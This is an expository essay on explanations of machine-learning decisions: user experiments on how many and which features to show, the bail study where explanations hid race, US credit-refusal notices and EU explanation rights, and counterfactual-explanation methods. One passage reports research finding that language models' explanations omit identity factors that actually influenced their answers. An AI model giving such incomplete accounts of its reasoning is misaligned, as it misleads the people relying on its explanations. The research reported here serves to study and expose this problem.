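| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Of the explanations built from influential parts of the input, quoted sentences helped most, though less than the models' step-by-step reasoning. A single word was useless. For a question about who patented an engine in 1805, the word was "Arthur", from which the judge can learn almost nothing about how the model will handle the next question. Showing the word with the sentence helped less than showing the sentence alone, much as irrelevant facts weakened relevant ones in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment. The fluent rewrites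 read better than the template but helped far less.

The sentence result is less reliable than it looks. The judge's prompts, as Hong and Roth print them, leave out the passage, so a quoted sentence gives the judge new text, which may contain the second answer. A random sentence raised accuracy for Llama by only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence clearly mattered. But some pairs of questions may concern the same sentence, and this alone would make the influential sentence more useful than a random one. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge instead, the gain from the influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9.

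Step-by-step reasoning held up better, with a gain of 17.9 points under DeepSeek-R1. But when GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the gain still averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama's own answers. Apparently, most of the information that helped GPT-5-mini was about the passage, and a smaller part was about Llama.

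## How many features to show, and which ones

LIME lets whoever runs it set K, the number of features in an explanation, so a developer could choose two or twenty. A shorter list should be easier to follow, but it may not help people use the model well.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area and distance from the subway. The model used either all eight or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Participants saw either the model's coefficients or just its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

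The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four versions and another 250 with no model. After practising on ten apartments, they went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the eight-feature model were worst, even compared with people who saw no coefficients. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it would have improved their estimates. But people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions.

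The last two apartments were chosen to make the model overprice them. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, nearly as much as the entire floor area did at $1,000 a square foot. Participants who could see the coefficients had the information needed to spot the problem, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who couldn't see them. The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and participants without a model estimated its sale price more accurately than those with one. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had similar results.

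Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why showing a model's workings could make its mistakes harder to catch. The first is that people who are busy reading coefficients may not notice that an apartment is odd. The second is anchoring, in which a number people already have in mind pulls their estimates towards it. People who could see the coefficients correctly predicted that the model would give a high price, and that guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. The others seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower anchor.

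The third experiment, with 1,000 people, collected everyone's own estimates before introducing the model, and the coefficients no longer did any harm. The fourth, with 800, removed the anchor by dropping the guessing step. The coefficients still made people worse at correcting the model, so anchoring can't fully explain the harm. Some of its participants also saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and among them the coefficients made no significant difference. That fits the attention account, although a warning that tells people where to look would probably help whatever the cause.

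Cutting the model from eight features to two made it easier to predict, but didn't make people better at using it. The two-feature display was complete, because that model used only two features. A selective explanation that showed two features of an eight-feature model would leave out six that affect the price, and people might predict that model less well.

### What slows a reader down

A limit on the number of features treats each one as equally hard to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested what makes explanations slow to use. They wrote rules about which food and medicine suit various aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or decide whether one would still be right if one fact changed. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments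 and kept 52 to 70 in each, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions, added about six seconds. Some versions defined the combination once under a name and then used the name, but people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination wherever it was needed. Repeating a condition in several lines made little difference. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy ahead of speed.

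The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since participants had to work through every concept but could skip lines that didn't apply. Still, it suggests that five familiar features may be easier to read than three that include "revolving utilisation", a lender's term for the share of a credit limit in use. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg (2026) selects features partly by how well people understand them.

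Readers also select among the features they are shown. The 20 undergraduates in *CoAX* (2026) saw only five attributes at a time, but still concentrated on a few and ignored the rest.

### Newer experiments on length

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that a perfect reasoner who already had the model's input and output would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them, because the explanation contains no new information about the right answer. It can only make the existing information easier to use, so the right number of features depends on the reader's limits.

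The experiment also varied the number of features. The task was to decide whether a small language model had been trained on toxic comments, given between one and five features of its internal activity. For the perfect reasoner, the value of the features stopped rising at three. The judge was another language model, standing in for a person. One or two features didn't improve its accuracy, while three, four and five raised it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points. The fourth and fifth features added almost no new information but seem to have helped the judge anyway, though they might distract a person.

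Experiments with people have mostly measured opinions. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) asked participants to compare explanations of why a program had scheduled meetings at certain times. They preferred two reasons to three, and preferred two to four about twice as strongly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. Some read all the reasons for an action, some only the reasons for taking it instead of a named alternative, and some none. The shorter explanations produced more trust than the full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six situations, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read nothing.

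When Winikoff showed participants both explanations side by side, they preferred the shorter one in two situations and the full one in two others. In one situation where they preferred the full one, the short explanation covered why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff thinks people may not have had tossing in mind. If so, the explanation was short because it answered a question they hadn't asked.

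These results don't identify a best number of features. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that, in earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, accuracy was highest with at most 8 concepts per explanation, though many participants were content with more. People often like short explanations and trust them more, but neither the scheduling study nor Winikoff's tested whether they help people catch mistakes. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), an observational study of real conversations with AI systems, warns that a general instruction to "be concise" could remove material people need when a subject is new to them.

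### Choosing what the reader would call relevant

The L1 penalty and LIME choose features by their effect on the model's output. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also filters them by whether the recipient would consider them relevant. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a classifier that was right about 85% of the time. LIME picked the ten words that mattered most to each prediction, and the screen highlighted them in blue for positive and red for negative.

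To learn what people considered relevant, the researchers showed them ten other reviews, chosen to cover as many influential words as possible. One group wrote down the words they thought important. Another group saw the words that LIME had highlighted and agreed or disagreed with each. The researchers then trained a small logistic regression on these answers to predict which words in a new review the person would call relevant. The model used word embeddings, which are similar for words used in similar ways, so if someone had approved "excellent", it would probably count "superb" as relevant too. The screen greyed out highlighted words that the model predicted the person would not call relevant, but did not remove them.

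In the first study, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, and the classifier was wrong on half of them. Selection had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance. People who reacted to LIME's choices approved 52 words each on average, while those who wrote down their own supplied only 11. Their most common words were all positive, and the regression trained on their words often greyed out "best" and "like", which are relevant to a film review.

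The second study had 161 new participants, who gave no input. The researchers instead used the majority opinion of the people who had reacted to LIME's choices in the first study. When each participant saw a random set of reviews, selection cut overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5% of the cases in which the classifier was wrong, and accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%. These figures imply that people followed the classifier's correct predictions about as often with selection (roughly 95% of the time) as without it (94%), so selection didn't simply make them more suspicious of the classifier.

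This result is good but fragile. It comes from two groups of about 40 people, and two other groups who saw the original 20 reviews showed no improvement. Lai and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to that set of reviews, because two of the reviews accounted for many of the errors. The classifier also made far more mistakes in the experiment than it normally would. If people behaved the same way when it was right 85% of the time, accuracy would rise by about 3 points instead of 7.

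Selection probably helped because people already know which words express an opinion about a film. When the classifier was wrong, it had often treated words like "this" and "to" as evidence for the wrong answer. Greying these out raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 36% to 44%. Someone who didn't know which features should matter couldn't make this kind of correction.

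In both studies, people who saw selective explanations felt they understood the classifier better. They rated it more useful only in the first study, where they had provided the input themselves. In that study, they also found the work more mentally demanding. But Lai and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's understanding had improved, and feeling helped can be a bad sign. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that as explanations became better at convincing people that an answer was correct, people became worse at noticing wrong answers.

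Relevance to the task is also the wrong way to choose features for some readers. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to know that it relies on "this" and "to". Lai and colleagues suggest showing engineers the features they would find abnormal, and rejected loan applicants the features they could change. The relevant features for an auditor looking for bias include race and gender.

### Leaving out race

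Asking people what they expect to see and then showing it to them can also deceive them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and all agreed that it should not use race or gender.

The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. It was a page of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. The researchers also produced three explanations of it, each a simpler set of rules that gave almost the same outputs. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

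| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the classifier | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Removing race and gender accounted for most of the increase. Adding the reassuring facts made no difference while race and gender were still included, and the gap between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two people in groups of about ten. Even with groups this small, the jump from about 10% to 70% or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had been told that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

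Explanations can leave out such features even when nobody intends to deceive. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured how much different parts of a question affected the answers of language models, including GPT-4o, and compared this with the models' explanations. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations consistently left out people's identities, regardless of how much these had affected the answer. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), language models recommended an adviser to a client described by 18 features and gave their top three reasons, which were not reliably the three with the most influence. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models explaining another model's predictions mentioned protected attributes such as race in only 1.1% to 6.8% of cases. Outside one dataset, 45 of the 46 mentions were disclaimers that the predictive model had not used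 the attribute.

### Can anyone catch the omission?

One reply is to check explanations for faithfulness before anyone relies on them. But all three bail explanations would have passed the usual check, which counts how often an explanation gives the same output as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee faithfulness when two features always occur together, like the cars and highways in the earlier example. If everyone from group A in a set of records rents a home and everyone from group B owns one, an explanation that mentions only renting will match the output of a classifier that decides by group.

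A better check is to change one feature at a time. If someone invents a renter from group B and runs the classifier, its output will follow the group and contradict the explanation. *Walk the Talk?* exposed the missing identities by measuring effects this way. But the check needs access to the model, which a defendant or loan applicant rarely has. It would also miss bias in a model that had replaced race with a closely correlated postcode. A more accurate explanation also may not give people a more accurate understanding of the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes this link as largely untested.

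The other reply is to let people see the full account if they want it. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six of the law students in their study a tool for asking further questions, such as how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier, close to the result for people who read its actual rules. The sample was very small, and all six had already told the researchers that race should not be used, so they knew what to ask about.

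In the apartment experiments, participants who saw the model's coefficients from the start were worse at catching its mistakes. Yet Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used those same coefficients to design cases the model would get wrong, after noticing how much it would overvalue extra bathrooms. The coefficients helped the researchers find a fault but distracted participants who were pricing an apartment. The researchers suggest, but did not test, hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. That would remove the distraction, but a judge who saw only the third bail explanation would have had little reason to ask.

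## Letters telling applicants why credit was refused

Lenders in the United States must write to the loan applicants they reject, so applicants don't have to know what to ask. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, and it applies whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. Lenders were therefore writing selective explanations of computed scores decades before LIME existed. Lawyers call the letter an adverse action notice, and adverse action includes refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit.

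### What the letter must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes the detailed rules as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach the qualifying score, since either statement, even if true, would tell her little more than that she was refused.

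In its official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB sets no number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no evidence for four, and the experiments described in the previous section didn't identify a best number either. A lender can't drop an awkward reason to keep the letter short, because the commentary forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. Every reason in the letter must also be a factor that the lender actually considered. If Lakkaraju and Bastani's classifier had decided on loans instead of bail, their third explanation would have broken both rules, since it omitted race and gender and listed facts that the classifier didn't use.

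Some lenders score applications first and then have an employee review the ones that pass. If the employee turns an applicant down, the reasons given must come from the review, not the score. Lipton's Difference Condition leads to much the same result, because passing the scoring stage doesn't distinguish the refused applicant from the people who got loans.

The commentary requires much less detail about how a factor counted. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time, which most people could guess. But the commentary also gives "age of automobile" as a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and few people would know whether the lender preferred an older car or a newer one. A letter can therefore be faithful and still leave its reader unable to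 predict what the lender would do with a different application. The CFPB's sample form is a checklist with entries such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided".

Many applicants also receive a second list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit. This list can't replace the reasons for refusal that ECOA requires, because it explains only why the score was low, and the lender might have refused because of something that never entered the score.

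### Compared with whom?

A scoring system gives points for each factor and adds them up. To say which factors were the principal reasons for a low total, the lender has to compare the applicant's points with somebody else's. The commentary describes two acceptable ways of doing this:

- Find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark.
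- Find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 80.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall, near the pass mark | Shortfall, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 70 | 5 | 30 |
| Debt | 30 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Length of history | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
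| Total | 80 | 105 | 140 | 25 | 60 |

Her largest shortfall is in debt (15 points) when she is compared with people who only just passed, and in payment history (30 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Her application and the scoring system are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of foil. These shortfalls are also her SHAP values with the minus signs removed, so the problem of choosing a reference group arose under Regulation B long before SHAP existed.

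With only three factors, a lender could print all of them, and the choice of comparison group would affect only their order. If a system uses twenty factors and the letter has room for four reasons, that choice can determine whether a factor appears at all. The commentary lets the lender choose. It also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of *either* comparison, which gives lenders a lot of freedom when the two comparisons give different results.

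Most applicants would ask why the lender refused them rather than approving them, and the comparison with people near the pass mark seems better suited to that question. Suppose this applicant had 45 points for payment history instead of 40. She would then match the people who had just passed, so payment history couldn't explain why they got credit and she didn't. Yet it would still come first in the comparison with all applicants, with a shortfall of 25 points against 20 for debt. The group of all applicants also includes people the lender refused.

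Neither comparison shows her what to do next. She needs 20 more points, which she could get by raising her debt score to 50 or her payment history score to 60. The letter doesn't have to include any of these numbers, so she might follow its hint about debt and raise that score only to 45, the average for successful applicants near the pass mark. Her total would then be 95, and the lender would refuse her again.

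### When the lender can't explain its own model

Machine learning made the rule harder to follow, because most such models don't assign separate points to each factor. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that a lender must still give specific reasons when its algorithm is too complex for anyone to identify them. A lender can't use its failure to understand its own model as a defense, and it may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

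Lenders can use methods such as LIME and SHAP to estimate the reasons. The CFPB warned in an endnote that these after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that the lender must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for some models. The check matters because LIME can be unstable, as Zhou and colleagues found. A lender whose software returned different factors on each run would struggle to defend any one list as the principal reasons.

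According to the circular, courts and Congress expected the letters to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to teach applicants how to improve their credit or correct a mistake. These purposes can require different reasons, because an applicant who wants to improve her chances needs to know what she can change, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know the factor the lender is most reluctant to disclose.

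A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed lenders that give vague reasons by ticking the nearest entry on the sample form. Some models use data from outside the credit file, such as where people shop, and the form has no entry for these. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, the bureau thought that giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that her profession mattered because it affected income. It also thought that a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of her shopping would probably have to disclose more than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop or goods.

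A guideline of four reasons limits how many a lender gives but not how broad they are, so a lender could describe almost any model with four reasons as broad as "credit history" and "finances". The circular closed this loophole because the bureau wanted reasons specific enough for the applicant to recognize what had counted against her. The bureau also pointed out that specific wording matters more because lenders don't have to explain how a factor is connected to the decision. Someone who reads that she lost credit because of purchases at a particular kind of shop can at least dispute the fact or object to the practice.

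### Do the circulars still stand?

The CFPB withdrew both guidance documents on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of others, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on April 2, 2026, still listed both as withdrawn. The bureau had called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" while it reviewed its guidance, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

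The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars never had the force of law. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes them as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organization, points out that the Act, Regulation B and its official commentary all remained in place, and that the bureau criticized none of the withdrawn documents individually (NCLC 2025). NCLC writes for lawyers who sue lenders and has an interest in this reading, but it is plainly right on the main point. The regulation and its commentary require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons and forbid them from just ticking the closest box, with no exception for complicated models.

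Applicants have lost the bureau's worked examples, such as the one about professions, and lenders probably face less pressure to comply. The bureau did not intend to prioritize enforcing the withdrawn guidance, according to its notice, which the NCLC article quotes. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce the law, and courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive.

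The bureau may since have changed its position. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, told mortgage lenders that the bureau had issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, again requiring specific reasons from lenders that use complex algorithms. This needs confirmation from the bureau, because the description closely matches the 2022 circular, which was also numbered 03, and because the bureau had announced a year earlier that it would issue guidance only to reduce the burden on companies. The practical difference for lenders is small, since Regulation B requires specific reasons with or without a new circular.

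According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results even if nobody intended them. Cooley's list of main changes includes nothing about statements of reasons. So if an applicant's postcode was a principal reason for refusing her credit, the lender must still tell her, but she can no longer use Regulation B to argue that using the postcode is unlawful simply because of its effect on one racial group.

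### The European version

Under Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025 on what this phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak.

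The court held that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete account of the calculation can therefore fail as an explanation in law, for much the same reason that Miller and Hilton thought it would fail in conversation. The court connected the duty to explain to the person's right to contest the decision, which is hard to exercise without understanding the decision.

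The judges also suggested that it might be enough for a company to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation is more detailed in one respect than the American rule requires. A US lender can give just "debt" as a reason, whereas a lender following the court's suggestion would say roughly how much less debt would have changed the outcome. But the ruling doesn't settle which change to report when several would work. The applicant in the example could have passed with 20 more points for either debt or payment history, so a European lender would also have to choose which to report.

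Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court decided that a company can't withhold an explanation just by calling its method a secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions that a person ultimately made. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organization that used a high-risk AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. High-risk uses under the Act include assessing people's creditworthiness. "Main elements" resembles "principal reasons", but the article doesn't specify how many elements to give or how to find them. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide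 one. It could therefore add little in lending, because besides the GDPR, the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive entitles borrowers to an explanation when a lender assesses them by automated means.

Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal didn't change Article 86's start date, but the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so it may have no effect on lenders until the definition applies.

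### What a short list of reasons takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued that American principal reasons and European counterfactuals have the same weakness. In their view, both highlight a few features and withhold the rest, and whoever chooses the features relies on assumptions that the applicant never sees.

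The first is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. A model treats income and time in the current job as separate numbers. An applicant who learns that her income is too low may find a better-paid job, but this resets her time in the job to zero, so she could act on the letter and end up with a lower score.

Software can search for the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision, but somebody also has to decide how to compare features, such as whether $5,000 more income is a smaller change than two more years of credit history. A common solution is to measure each change against how much that feature varies among the people in the data. Barocas and colleagues objected that this scale doesn't show how hard the change would be for a particular person. An extra $5,000 could be much harder to earn for a nurse on a fixed pay scale than for a salesman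 on commission.

The changes an applicant makes to get approved can also affect her life outside the credit decision. If she empties her savings to pay off debt, she might get the loan and then be unable to pay a medical bill. The advice also depends on how the model behaves. If the lender retrains it before she applies again, the target may have changed. If the model isn't monotonic, meaning that further improvement on some factor can sometimes lower the score, she might be refused because she exceeded the target. Even if she is approved, loan terms vary, and she may be offered a very high interest rate.

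Some of these problems have practical solutions. A lender can build a model in which higher income never lowers the score if nothing else changes. It can promise to honor its advice for six months, even if it updates the model, and it can state the interest rate it would have offered if the applicant had already made the suggested change. Regulators could require a single comparison group, so that lenders couldn't pick whichever one produced more convenient reasons. None of this would be technically difficult, but honoring old advice could cost the lender money if its new model showed that the advice had been wrong.

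To give an applicant useful advice, a lender would have to know what she can change and what she cares about. It can guess, which means making choices on her behalf, or ask, which means collecting more information about her life. Barocas and colleagues saw this as a paradox, because such explanations are meant to respect people's autonomy. The lender could instead offer several routes to approval and let her choose. But each extra route makes the letter longer and reveals more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret from competitors and from people trying to game it.

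A defender of the American rule might answer that principal reasons record what counted against the applicant and were never advice, so she can decide what to do about them. That fairly answers the objection about actions, since a person who finds an error in her file needs only to correct it. But the lender still chooses which reasons she sees, and that choice can hide an error too. Suppose the applicant in the example lost 25 points for payment history because of a missed payment that belonged to somebody else. With the error corrected, she would score 105 and pass. A lender that compared her with people near the pass mark might still name debt as the only principal reason, because she was just 5 points behind them on payment history, and she would have no cause to check her payment record.

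A Colorado law will instead require banks, from January 1, 2027, to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct inaccuracies, Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. A full list of data would be a poor answer to "why did you refuse me?" because it doesn't separate what mattered from what didn't, but it would let this applicant find the missed payment that wasn't hers.

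## Finding the smallest change that alters the output

A loan applicant who sees all her data still has to work out which changes would have got her the loan. Software can search for the smallest such change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people that change as a counterfactual explanation. The applicant can use it without understanding the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered application. A single run can't confirm LIME's coefficients, because they describe an approximation of the model.

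### Why the answers come out short

Developers train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its outputs are right. Wachter and colleagues did the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input until the output reaches a target. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *y*′ the target, the search looks for the altered input *x*′ that makes

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

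as small as possible. The first term is the penalty for missing the target, and *d* is the distance from the original input. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, they suggested

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over the features *k*. MAD stands for median absolute deviation, a measure of how much a feature typically varies. To calculate it for income, find the median income in the data, note how far each person's income is from it, and take the median of those gaps. Dividing by the MAD puts pounds and years on one scale, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The absolute values work like the L1 penalty, applied here to changes in the input instead of coefficients.

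Suppose a model's score is 2*a* + *b* + *c*, each feature has a MAD of 1, and the score has to rise by 4. Each unit of *a* adds two points, while each unit of *b* or *c* adds one, so *a* needs the smallest change per point. The best solution raises *a* by 2 and leaves *b* and *c* unchanged.

Minimizing the sum of the squared changes gives a different answer. Squaring penalizes large changes much more than small ones, so the best solution spreads the change across the features. Each feature changes in proportion to the points it adds per unit, so *a* changes twice as much as *b* or *c*.

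| Change in *a*, *b*, *c* | Rise in score | Absolute cost | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.33, 0.67, 0.67 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0, 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The absolute cost therefore produces a sentence about one feature, while the squared cost produces a sentence about three. The search stops slightly short of the target because closing the remaining gap would add more to the distance term than it would remove from the error term. With λ at 1, the search raises *a* by 1.875 and the score by 3.75. With λ at 10, it misses the target by 0.025 points.

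The choice of scale matters as much as the choice between absolute and squared distances. If *b* had a MAD of 4, raising it by 4 would count as a distance of only 1, and the explanation would be a change in *b* instead of *a*, even though the model was the same.

Wachter and colleagues showed that the smallest change depends on how distance is measured. They used a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT entrance exam score and race, and looked for the smallest change that would make it predict an average result. One student with a grade average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48 had an above-average prediction. Unscaled squared distance gave an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an LSAT score of 45.9, because grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores and even a drastic change in them counted as small. Scaling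 each feature by its spread gave 3.5 and 33.1. Absolute distance left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered only the LSAT score, to 32.4.

### Changes that nobody could make

The data coded white students as 0 and black students as 1, but the search treated race as a continuous number and returned values such as 0.4 and −0.3. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. For both black students in their examples, that result changed their race to white. One of them, with an LSAT score of 28, would have needed a score of 33.5 and a different race to get an average prediction.

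This is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that race affected the prediction. The explanations for the three white students didn't mention race, even though the same network made their predictions. A counterfactual explanation that leaves out race therefore can't show that a model ignores race.

The search also changes each feature without accounting for its effect on the others. Wachter and colleagues trained another network to estimate diabetes risk from eight features, and its explanations usually changed only one or two. According to one explanation, a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. But anything that changed her insulin would probably change her glucose too. The researchers defended the simplification because people can use such explanations to look for errors in their records, and correcting one wrong entry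 doesn't alter the others. That defense is fair for someone checking her file, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what causes what. The researchers accepted that an accurate causal model might serve experts better.

Decisions about photographs are even harder to explain this way. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers solve almost the same problem. They look for the smallest change to a picture that changes its label, and often find one too faint for a person to see. Telling someone that a classifier would have labelled the picture as a different animal if thousands of pixels had been imperceptibly different explains very little. Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether the altered input is possible matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

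### Several routes to the same output

The smallest change may not be unique. If *b* had a MAD of 2 in the three-feature example, raising *a* by 2 would count as the same size of change as raising *b* by 4, or as raising *a* by 1 and *b* by 2. The explanation a person received could then depend on where the search started. Wachter and colleagues started their search from several random points and suggested showing people more than one result.

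Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the objective. Their method, DiCE, searches for several altered inputs at once. It keeps their average distance from the original small but gives a bonus for distance from one another. With two altered inputs a distance *D* apart, the bonus is

1 − 1/(1 + *D*)².

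Two identical suggestions get a bonus of 0, two at a distance of 1 get 0.75, and two at a distance of 3 get 0.94. The bonus therefore strongly discourages near-duplicates but does little to push suggestions further apart once they clearly differ. DiCE can then shorten each suggestion by undoing small changes to numerical features one at a time, as long as the output stays changed.

In one example, a classifier predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high school education and a service job would earn no more than $50,000 a year. DiCE found four ways to change the prediction. In one, she was 34 and self-employed, with a doctorate. In another, she had been to professional school, was married and worked 57 hours a week instead of 45. A third changed her to a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree.

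More options improve the chance that one suits the person, but any of them can still be impossible. On this income data, over a third of the suggestions that changed someone's education were infeasible. Most of these gave the person a higher degree without raising their age, and others took away a degree they already had. Mothilal and colleagues filtered them out with two rules: education can't fall, and more education takes time. A user can also hold some features constant or limit their range. Neither education rule removes the advice to get married, which Mothilal and colleagues attributed to married people in the data having higher incomes.

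Variety also has drawbacks. DiCE's suggestions were further from the original than those of methods that looked only for close ones. Reading and comparing several suggestions takes effort too, and Mothilal and colleagues left the question of when extra options become a burden to later work.

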